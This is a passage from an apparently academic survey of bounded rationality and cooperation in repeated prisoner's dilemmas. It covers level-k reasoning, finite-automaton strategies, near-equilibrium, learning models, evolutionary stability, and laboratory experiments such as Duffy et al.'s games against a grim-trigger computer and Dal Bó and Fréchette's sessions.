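A better answer is that some games leave little room for disagreement. In the 11–20 game, 19 is the best reply both to somebody who asks for 20 and to somebody who picks at random. In other games, experimenters can ask people what they expect. Gill and Rosokha's version of level 0 is supported by the first supergame of their experiment, in which 187 of the 394 subjects held nearly uniform beliefs. But the experimenters had just shown the subjects a list of ten strategies. Without that list, "equally likely" would have no definite meaning, because a repeated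 game has an unlimited number of possible strategies. Some subjects may also have given nearly equal answers because they had no opinion.

Arad and Rubinstein raise the related objection that researchers have applied level-k models to games in which the starting point isn't common knowledge. In one such game, where one player hides something and another looks for it, an analysis of subjects' own arguments found no common starting point. If Ann starts from random choice and Bob from unconditional cooperation, she can't predict what he will do just from knowing that he takes one more step than she does.

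### Unable to go further, or doubtful that others will?

A low level of reasoning doesn't necessarily mean limited ability. Ann may stop after two steps because she can't take a third, or because she doesn't expect Bob to take a second. Alaoui and Penta separate a player's own cognitive bound from her beliefs about how others reason. People's choices can change when they face a different opponent, even though their ability hasn't changed.

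Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, looked for people who could have reasoned more steps than they did. The paper, which follows their earlier work with Willemien Kets, distinguishes between believing that a partner is rational and believing only that she has some method for choosing, which might be irrational.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Ann has a move that is best whatever Bob does. If she makes it, Bob earns 16 from move b and 14 from move d. She might instead choose a move that could pay her exactly 6, because 6 is her lucky number. In that case Bob earns 2 from b and 20 from d. If he is certain that she is rational, he picks b. If he thinks there is one chance in five that she will follow her lucky number, he picks d, which gives him 15.2 on average, compared with 13.2 from b.

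The second Bob isn't certain that Ann is rational, but he is thinking about how she thinks. To detect this kind of reasoning, Friedenberg and Kneeland use a second game in which Bob's payoffs are the same but Ann's are attached to different moves. If Bob thinks she chooses without any method, he has no reason to expect her to behave differently in the second game, so he makes the same move in both. Both Bobs in the example would change their move.

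In the experiment, at least 60 per cent of subjects reasoned further about their partners' methods than about their rationality. Something other than limited ability must therefore have stopped these subjects from assuming more rationality. They earned more than the others on average, so their doubts about their partners' rationality may have been sensible.

Jin (2021), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, found more evidence of limited ability. She used ring games in which subjects needed an extra step of reasoning to make the best reply for their level. More than half of those at levels 2 and 3 failed to take it, and a separate test of cognitive ability supported the conclusion that they had reached their limit. These results suggest that both explanations apply to a substantial number of people. They don't contradict Friedenberg and Kneeland's results, because the two experiments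 used different games and different definitions of a step.

The difference matters for repeated cooperation. If Ann defects because she can't work out that Bob would reward her for cooperating, telling her more about him may not help. If she defects because she doubts that he has worked it out, a promise from him might be enough. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, more able subjects were more likely to reach level 2, so ability seems to play a part. But the much larger change between the first supergame and the last took place within a single session. Subjects' general reasoning ability is unlikely to have improved that quickly, but they could easily have learned more about the strategies and the other players.

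## What if memory and calculation are limited?

Level-k players take only a few steps of reasoning, but they can carry out any strategy, however complicated. Other theorists keep equilibrium but limit which strategies players can use or how carefully they choose among them. Assuming that players can use every possible strategy is unrealistic. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, points out that writing down the number of strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

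### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton, or machine for short, has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move then determines the next state. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both start in state 1 and need two states:

| | Move | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger, state 1** | Cooperate | Stay in 1 | Go to 2 |
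| **Grim trigger, state 2** | Defect | Stay in 2 | Stay in 2 |
| **Tit-for-tat, state 1** | Cooperate | Stay in 1 | Go to 2 |
| **Tit-for-tat, state 2** | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay in 2 |

The number of states is a rough measure of a strategy's complexity. Always defecting needs only one.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the running example for exactly 100 rounds, without discounting, and Bob uses grim trigger. Ann's best plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns her 101 instead of 100. But her machine has to count the rounds, because Bob makes the same move in all of them, so she can't tell from his moves which round it is. If the machine returned to an earlier state while both were cooperating, it would repeat the same loop and never defect. So it needs 99 states in which it cooperates and another in which it defects.

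If Ann has only 50 states, she can't plan a first defection later than round 50. Defecting then earns her 51, while cooperating throughout earns 100. If Bob has the same limit, grim trigger on both sides is an equilibrium, even though both know which round is the last. In the running example, this holds whenever both machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. Unlike in the reputation model, neither player has to suspect the other of being irrational.

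People can count to 100, so such a tight limit isn't very plausible. Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that the limits can be much looser. For any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players' limits are between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 3 and a million rounds, assuming that is long enough for the theorem, each limit could be anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states.

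A machine with 10^18 states could count to a million, so plain grim trigger no longer works. In Neyman's equilibrium, the players choose their machines at random. Roughly, each machine has to track a complicated pattern of play, which leaves too few states for counting as well. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and needs this kind of upper limit on only one machine.

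Some limit is necessary. A machine with a state for every possible record of the partner's moves, or about 10^30 states for 100 rounds, can carry out any strategy. Neyman notes that with machines that large, the ordinary equilibria return, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting in every round. Complexity matters even though constant defection is as simple as a strategy can be, because players defect early in case their partner defects slightly later, and defecting later at the right moment takes a complicated strategy.

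### When every state has a cost

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986), players choose machines to play a game that never ends. They care first about their long-run average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states, as though each state took a little effort to maintain.

Even a slight preference for fewer states undermines grim trigger. When Ann and Bob both use it, neither ever punishes, so neither enters state 2. Ann can drop that state and earn as much as before. But once she can't punish, Bob does better by defecting. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

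A threat can survive if the machine state that carries it out is also used in normal play. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns exploiting each other. Each machine has one state that defects and one that cooperates, and it leaves the defecting state only after the partner has cooperated. If Bob defects when it is his turn to cooperate, Ann's machine keeps defecting until he cooperates. When they alternate, each averages 0.5 a round, half of what they would get from joint cooperation. Rubinstein's solution requires that players have no wish to change or shrink their machines at any point in the game. The only long-run outcomes are then permanent defection and taking turns exploiting each other.

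Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, used ordinary Nash equilibrium instead, so players choose their machines once, at the start. This makes joint cooperation possible again, but in a strange form. In the running example, both machines could defect for two rounds and then cooperate, going back to the beginning if the partner later defects. Neither player can drop the punishing states, because the opening uses them. Rubinstein's stricter solution rules out this arrangement, since both players would want to discard those states after round 2.

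Rubinstein and Abreu found that in symmetric games where each player has two moves, every equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players must either mix joint cooperation with joint defection or mix the two outcomes in which one exploits the other. This excludes most of the payoffs the folk theorem allows, including those from the schedule in which Ann exploits Bob every fourth round. Bob makes the same move in every round of that schedule, so he would switch to a machine with one state, and Ann would then exploit him in every round.

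This still leaves many equilibria, and how many are ruled out depends on the details of the model. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that if memory is costly and players can use randomised machines, all the folk theorem's payoffs are again possible in equilibrium. The argument against grim trigger also assumes that Ann is sure she will never need to punish. In every experiment described so far, some partners defected. If Ann might meet one of them, her second state protects her from being exploited repeatedly, which is worth far more than the tiny cost of keeping that state.

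### Ignoring small gains

In 1978 Roy Radner suggested another kind of bounded rationality. As Rubinstein describes the result, players can come close to full cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if each strategy only has to be almost a best reply to the other. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a near-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, where ε is the largest gain players will ignore.

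If Ann and Bob both use grim trigger for 100 rounds, Ann could gain 1 by defecting in the last round, which averages 0.01 a round over the whole game. If both ignore gains that small, they cooperate to the end. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would need to ignore only 0.001 a round.

But in the last round the gain from defecting is still 1, and it is hard to see why Ann should still divide it by 100. Suppose instead that she reconsiders before each round and ignores any gain that averages 0.1 or less over the rounds that remain. If Bob does the same, they can cooperate for 91 rounds and defect in the last nine. Defecting in round 91 would gain either of them 1 over the last ten rounds, an average of 0.1, which is just small enough to ignore. This looks more like what people do, but it requires a much larger tolerance. It also gives Ann no reason to expect cooperation, because every exact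 equilibrium is also a near-equilibrium, including the one in which both always defect.

### What do the players still have to know?

The 1985 paper obtains cooperation while keeping strict utility maximisation and complete information, the usual assumption that the players know the game they are in. The limits on the machines are part of that game. If Ann can count to 99 and wrongly thinks Bob can count to 100, she will plan to defect in round 99. She therefore needs to know how complicated his strategy can be, much as she needed to know how likely he was to play tit-for-tat.

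Players also need the right expectations about each other's machines. There are only finitely many machines of a given size, so Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem now applies even to a supergame with no fixed end. But Ann and Bob still have to know each other's conjectures. Grim trigger and constant defection both fit on a two-state machine, so neither player can work out from the size limit alone which one to expect.

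These models also don't limit the reasoning that goes into choosing a machine. Rubinstein says explicitly that he leaves out the effort of working out the best rule and considers only the effort of operating it. A player's machine may have just two states, but the player chooses it as well as someone with unlimited reasoning ability could. I think the machine models therefore describe poor memory much better than poor reasoning.

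Near-equilibrium reduces what players need to know a little further. Suppose Bob plans to cooperate until a certain round, or until Ann defects if that happens first, and to defect from then on. Ann doesn't know which round he has chosen, but grim trigger earns her at most 2 less over the whole game than the best reply. Over 100 rounds that is at most 0.02 a round, so if she ignores such small amounts, she doesn't need to know. Grim trigger doesn't do this well against every strategy. If Bob uses suspicious tit-for-tat, which starts by defecting, grim trigger locks both of them into defection and earns her almost 1 less a round than the best reply.

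### Playing a partner with no secrets

When people fail to cooperate in an experiment, they may have calculated badly or doubted their partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed the doubt. Their subjects played against a computer and knew that it used grim trigger. Before starting, they had to pass a quiz on how it would respond, and in every round the screen showed the computer's next move before they chose their own. The subjects had no other person to be kind to, and each value of δ had only one best strategy.

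The payoffs made that strategy simple. As in the running example, a subject should cooperate in every round if δ is above 1/2 and defect in every round if it is below. Each subject played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ. The three groups were students, online workers, and a second group of students who played with mostly higher values of δ. Cooperating was best in 8 supergames for each of the first two groups and in 16 for the third.

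| | Students | Online workers | Students, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| **Made the best choice every time** | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| **Cooperated at least once after defecting** | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| **Did so in three or more supergames** | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| **Share of possible gain earned** | 84% | 78% | 71% |

The last row compares subjects' earnings with those of the best policy, after subtracting the lowest total anyone could have earned.

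Cooperating after defecting is always a mistake here, because once a subject defects, the computer defects in every later round. A few such choices may have been slips, or attempts to check that the computer worked as described, but these explanations are less convincing for the many subjects who made them in several supergames. Risk aversion doesn't explain the overall pattern either. It should make people defect more, but at δ = 0.4, where defecting was best, about half cooperated in the first round.

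Removing doubt about what the other player would do seemed to help. In the first group of students, who played against a computer, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Using Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, Duffy and colleagues calculate that cooperation between people would rise only from 16 to 63 per cent over the same range, even after 25 supergames. These figures come from different experiments, so the exact difference doesn't mean much. But almost a quarter of the students playing the computer still defected at δ = 0.7, even though they knew it would return cooperation. Lack of common knowledge can't be the reason, because the computer's choices didn't depend on any beliefs about the students.

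The machine models also don't predict the mistakes that subjects made. For any given δ, the best reply to the computer needs only one state. Many subjects switched back and forth, which is more complicated and earned them less. In the longer games, 86 per cent of subjects would have earned more by cooperating in every round of every supergame, whatever the value of δ. Their main difficulty was probably that they didn't see which strategy was best, or didn't stick to it, rather than that it was too complicated to carry out.

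### Gambling on the end

Some of the switching seems to have been deliberate. In all three groups, about three-quarters of the subjects had at least one supergame in which they cooperated and then defected for the rest of it, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. This would be the ideal strategy for a subject who knew which round was the last. But the chance of another round never changed, so if cooperating was right in the first round, it was right in every later one.

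One student in a supergame with δ = 0.85 cooperated for five rounds and then defected. The supergame lasted fifteen rounds, and the student earned 765 points instead of the 1,125 that cooperation would have brought. Such gambles sometimes succeeded in the shorter games, and a few subjects earned more than the best policy would have given them.

With experience, the subtler mistake of end-timing became more common, rising from 10 to 14 per cent of supergames among the first group of students and from 8 to 12 per cent among the online workers. Cooperation after defection, a more obvious mistake, became rarer but never disappeared.

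Duffy and colleagues doubt that people would make fewer errors against human partners, where the problem is harder. That is plausible for errors in general, but perhaps not for defecting on a gamble that the game is about to end. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, people playing each other hardly ever defected right after joint cooperation, so such gambles must have been rare. The games differed in many ways, but Duffy and colleagues' subjects may also have been readier to gamble because they had no human partner to cheat.

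### Who makes the mistakes?

Duffy and colleagues also gave subjects a seven-question cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 26 more points among the first group of students and 62 more among the online workers, out of average totals of around 3,800. High scorers were less likely to cooperate after they had defected. They were also more likely to stop cooperating in later rounds, so understanding the game better may have made them more tempted to time their defection to the end of the game.

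The test score did not predict how much a subject cooperated overall. But among low scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, clearly among the students and less clearly among the online workers. There was no such pattern among high scorers. Patience should have made no difference, because the supergames were over in minutes and everyone was paid at the end. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people combine a rough calculation of what cooperation is worth in this game with a sense of what it is usually worth in life, and that those who are less sure of the calculation rely more on that sense.

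In games between people, by contrast, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found in 2019 that players with higher cognitive ability cooperated more, made fewer mistakes and earned more. The researchers counted defecting right after joint cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy. The experiment with the computer suggests that some players who defected then may have done so deliberately, because they thought the game was about to end.

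## Can learning from experience replace common knowledge?

People in repeated-game experiments change what they do as they gain experience, so perhaps they reach equilibrium by observing what others do rather than deducing it. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, writes that game theory rests on two "heroic assumptions", maximisation and consistency. Consistency means that people's expectations about each other are correct. Common knowledge of strategies would guarantee this, but experience might too.

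Suppose the people of a large town repeatedly play the running example in pairs at δ = 3/4, with a new partner for each supergame. Everyone uses either grim trigger or constant defection. Each week a few people look at how common each strategy has been and switch to whichever is the best reply.

| Share using grim trigger at the start | Grim trigger earns | Always defecting earns | Where the town ends up |
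|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 1.00 | 0.80 | Everyone cooperates |
| **25%** | 0.25 | 0.50 | Everyone defects |

The dividing line is one third, the same as the belief threshold. The townspeople need to know their own payoffs and how often others cooperate, but not others' payoffs, whether others are rational, or what anybody expects of them. Once behavior in the town has settled, each person knows what the next partner will do and makes a best reply to it. That is enough for a Nash equilibrium, by Aumann and Brandenburger's preliminary observation.

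Learning also eliminates one of the three pairs of conjectures that the two-player theorem allowed, the one that corresponds to exactly a third of the town using grim trigger. Nobody has a reason to switch at that point, but a few extra cooperators or defectors would be enough to move the town toward cooperation or defection.

### Learning about a single partner

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) asked what players can learn about each other within a single infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with probabilities for the other players' possible strategies, chooses a best reply to those beliefs, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Players know their own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the players' initial beliefs don't rule out the strategies actually being played, they learn to predict each other's moves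 accurately, and play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is for each player to give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Suppose Bob's strategy involves no randomising and Ann initially gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Each time Bob makes a move that she had given a probability of one half or less, the probability she gives to his strategy at least doubles. That probability never falls and can't exceed 1, so Bob can make such a move at most six times, however long they play.

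Ann learns to predict Bob's moves, but she may never learn his strategy. Suppose she uses grim trigger and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he does too and a 10 per cent chance that he cooperates unconditionally. In fact he cooperates unconditionally, because he correctly believes that she would punish a defection. They cooperate forever, and neither ever makes a wrong prediction. Their strategies are not an equilibrium, since Ann could earn 2 in every round by defecting. But their moves are the same as those of two players using grim trigger, and the theorem guarantees only this. Ann keeps cooperating because she wrongly believes that Bob would probably punish a defection, and she never finds out otherwise because she never defects.

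The players may also learn to play a bad equilibrium. If Ann is at first 40 per cent sure that Bob will use grim trigger, and he is only 20 per cent sure that she will, she cooperates in the first round and he defects. From then on both defect, and each correctly predicts that the other will.

The theorem describes the long run, which most supergames never reach. At δ = 3/4, only about four in a thousand reach round 20. The theorem is therefore a better account of long partnerships than of the short supergames people play in laboratories.

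### Beliefs that leave out the best reply

Ann can't avoid ruling out the truth just by keeping an open mind, because no set of beliefs lets her learn to predict every possible partner. Whatever method she uses to forecast Bob's next move, there is a strategy under which he always makes the move she thinks less likely. She therefore has to concentrate on a narrower range of strategies and hope that it includes his.

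Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why it is hard for learning from experience to replace common knowledge. The 1996 version gives an example with matching pennies, which Rowena wins if her choice matches Colin's. Each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every time, and gives each possibility some probability.

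Rowena's best reply is to learn from Colin's first move. She can guess in the first round and then copy that move in every later round. None of the three strategies on her list does this, so if Colin has the same list, he was certain that she wouldn't do it. He plans in the same way, but plays the opposite of her first move. If both start with heads, she plays heads for ever, he switches to tails for ever, and she loses every round after the first. She has no reason to change, because she has seen Colin play both heads and tails, and the only explanation left on her list is that he is tossing a coin.

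A longer list doesn't solve the problem. For any strategy Rowena might settle on, Colin has one that defeats it in every round. If she could learn to predict his strategy, she wouldn't stick to hers. So if her strategy is a best reply to her beliefs, those beliefs must leave his out. But his strategy is just hers with the moves relabelled, so it would be odd for the players to consider one possible and not the other. If the list contains every strategy that a computer program could carry out, no program could carry out the best reply.

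This argument applies only partly to cooperation. Nachbar (2003) later points out that it doesn't apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the best move within a round, so an impatient player does best by always defecting, whatever she believes. In the running example at δ = 3/4, there is also no conflict if Ann and Bob consider only grim trigger and constant defection, because one of these strategies is a best reply whatever probabilities they assign to the two.

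With other beliefs, players can still see moves they had thought impossible. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to use tit-for-tat or to cooperate unconditionally. Her best reply is to defect twice, and then go back to cooperating if he has retaliated. This earns her 5.56, compared with 5 for always defecting and 4 for cooperating throughout. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, both defect in the first round, although each had ruled out that move by the other.

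Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Players need to be able to learn only the patterns of play that optimising players would produce, not every pattern on their list. Suppose Ann and Bob earn something only if they make different moves. If Ann always plays heads, Bob can defeat her strategy by always playing heads too, but then he also earns nothing. Ann needn't prepare for a partner who would harm himself for ever in order to harm her. With this weaker requirement, players can learn an equilibrium in many coordination games, though still not in matching pennies, where one player gains whatever the other loses.

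Norman's reply is encouraging for cooperation, because choosing between grim trigger and constant defection is a coordination game. But it shows only that suitable beliefs exist, not why Ann and Bob would hold them before they met.

Players could also give up Bayes' rule. In Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), each player adopts a hypothesis about the other's strategy, plays a nearly best reply to it, tests it against recent moves, and picks another if it fails. Foster and Young prove that such players can be close to equilibrium nearly all the time. Rowena would do better with this method than with Bayes' rule, because a long run of tails would make her reject the hypothesis that Colin was tossing a coin. However, the players may have to try very many hypotheses before they find a pair that fits.

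### Strategies that spread because they succeed

In evolutionary models, players don't need to form beliefs. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. He received 14 entries for the first and 62 for the second. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both. It can never defect more often than its partner, so it can't outscore any partner head to head, but it scored well with the many programs that would cooperate with it. When Axelrod simulated a population in which higher-scoring programs became more common, tit-for-tat again did best.

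These results depended on the other entries. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th.

Later theorists looked for strategies that could survive against any newcomer. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Grim trigger is not evolutionarily stable in the running example, because an unconditional cooperator also earns 4 when everybody cooperates. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than a third of the population, a constant defector earns more than 4 and can spread.

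Constant defection has a similar weakness. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which starts by defecting, earns 0 in a population of defectors, as they do. If its share of the population drifts above 47 per cent, ordinary tit-for-tat can invade, because suspicious partners cooperate with it in every second round. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable when the future matters enough. Boyd showed two years later that occasional mistakes can restore stability. If partners sometimes defect by accident, strategies that would punish a defection no longer earn exactly the same as strategies that wouldn't.

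Other models add a small chance that people change strategy at random, and predict where the population will spend most of its time. In the town, two-thirds of the people would have to switch at once to tip it from full cooperation into defection, but a third would be enough to tip it from full defection into cooperation. Over a very long period, the town should therefore mostly cooperate. When the belief threshold is above one half, the population should mostly defect, by the same reasoning.

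*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reviews this literature and finds that its conclusions depend heavily on the details of the models. For example, in a model by Oscar Volij in which the players are finite machines, the population ends up defecting however patient the players are. In a model of gift-giving by Phillip Johnson, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, cooperation lasts only if its benefit is considerably larger than an equilibrium requires.

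These models don't assume that people know anything about each other's minds, payoffs or rationality. Nobody has to know anything if children inherit their parents' strategies, but people who imitate successful players need to know which strategies those players are using, and the moves they see may not reveal this. The theorist also has to decide which strategies are available and which can appear by chance, much as level-k theorists have to decide what level 0 does.

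### What happens in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette wrote their review to introduce an experiment on how subjects' behavior changes as they learn. They recruited 266 students at New York University for 18 sessions. Each session used one of two values of δ and one of three rewards for joint cooperation, and kept δ and all payoffs fixed throughout. Subjects played between 23 and 77 supergames in a session and changed partners at random after each. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round of a supergame.

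| δ | Reward for joint cooperation | Belief threshold | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | Low | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| **1/2** | Medium | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| **1/2** | High | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| **3/4** | Low | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| **3/4** | Medium | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| **3/4** | High | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In five of the six rows, cooperation moved as the story of the town predicts, falling where it started below the threshold and rising where it started above. The medium reward shows this most clearly. Beginners cooperated more when δ was 1/2 than when it was 3/4, but over the whole session subjects cooperated more than three times as often when δ was 3/4. In the third row, the exception, cooperation started well above the threshold but averaged almost exactly the threshold, where a subject gains little by choosing one action over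 the other.

Subjects were also more likely to start a supergame by cooperating if their partner in the previous supergame had cooperated in its first round. The difference ranged from 7 percentage points, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, to 34 points with the medium reward at δ = 3/4.

Dal Bó and Fréchette built a learning model on this pattern. Each simulated subject believes that partners use either tit-for-tat or constant defection, which together account for about 80 per cent of what experienced subjects did. After each supergame, the subject updates the estimated share of cooperators and usually chooses the strategy with the higher expected payoff.

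Suppose Ann has had four partners, one of whom cooperated. If she gives them equal weight, she estimates a 25 per cent chance that the next will cooperate, and in the running example at δ = 3/4 she defects. If the next partner does cooperate, her estimate rises to 40 per cent and she starts to cooperate. If she instead counts only her last partner, her estimate jumps between 0 and 100 per cent. The model allows any weighting in between, and Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the weighting separately for each subject, except the fifth or so who always made the same first move.

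They then simulated 1,000 sessions for each version of the game. Average cooperation in the simulations differed from the real sessions by about 5 per cent, and cooperation rose or fell in the same versions. When they extended the simulations to 1,000 supergames, most of the change happened in the first 100. With the high reward, cooperation became almost universal at δ = 3/4 but stayed at around 40 per cent at δ = 1/2. In versions where the threshold was above one half, cooperation fell to about the level of one-shot games.

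The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated and checked the model on the same sessions. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used a harder test, predicting cooperation in data they had not used for estimation. In their model, payoffs and experience affect only the first round of each supergame, and every later move depends only on the previous round. It predicted cooperation at least as well as both models with more parameters and machine learning algorithms that are harder to interpret. People therefore seem to learn mainly whether to start by cooperating, rather than how to respond afterwards.

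Neither model proves that experience works by changing people's expectations. Ann may cooperate after meeting a cooperative partner because she now expects more cooperation, or she may be passing on a kindness. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, addressed this by asking subjects which strategies they thought others were using. Most subjects chose strategies that did well given their beliefs, and the beliefs became more accurate over time. This fits the idea that a partner's behaviour changes people's expectations, which then change their choices.

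The subjects studied by Aoyagi and colleagues hardly improved their beliefs in games with a random end, but they may already have learned most of what they were going to by the time they made their first forecasts.

### Luck and first meetings

If learning selects the equilibrium, small accidents early on can have lasting effects. Suppose 14 people each have a 40 per cent chance of starting with grim trigger in the running example. The average share of cooperators is above the threshold of one third, but in 28 per cent of such groups fewer than a third will start by cooperating, and the group will probably end up defecting. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, nine sessions had a threshold below one half. First-round cooperation rose between the first and last supergames in six of them and fell in three.

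Although the length of each supergame was random, subjects in four of the six versions were more likely to start a supergame by cooperating if the previous one had been long. They knew δ, but they seem to have treated a long supergame as evidence that the next would be long too.

Because their outcomes depend on history, learning models are poor at predicting what a particular small group will do. In a large population, accidents like the one in the group of 14 would mostly average out. Dependence on history is also partly a strength in explaining cooperation, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria and something has to select among them.

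A more serious limitation is that learning requires many similar encounters. Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects played dozens of supergames in under an hour, always with the same payoffs and the same pool of partners. Few people get so much practice at choosing a business partner or forming a cartel. With fewer encounters, they may not learn enough for it to matter. Embrey and colleagues found in simulations that learning can be even slower in games with a known end. People can also learn from what they hear about others' experiences, but they have to judge which of those experiences resemble their own situation.

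Learning explains first meetings least well. The models start from the beliefs people hold before they have any experience, and the first-supergame column in the table shows that those beliefs have little to do with the belief threshold. The beliefs aren't random, though. Gill and Rosokha found that subjects' initial beliefs matched others' behaviour quite well, and that people who said in a survey that they trusted others were more optimistic about cooperation and cooperated more. They may have learned this optimism from dealing with others outside the laboratory, in games with different payoffs and no stated value of δ.
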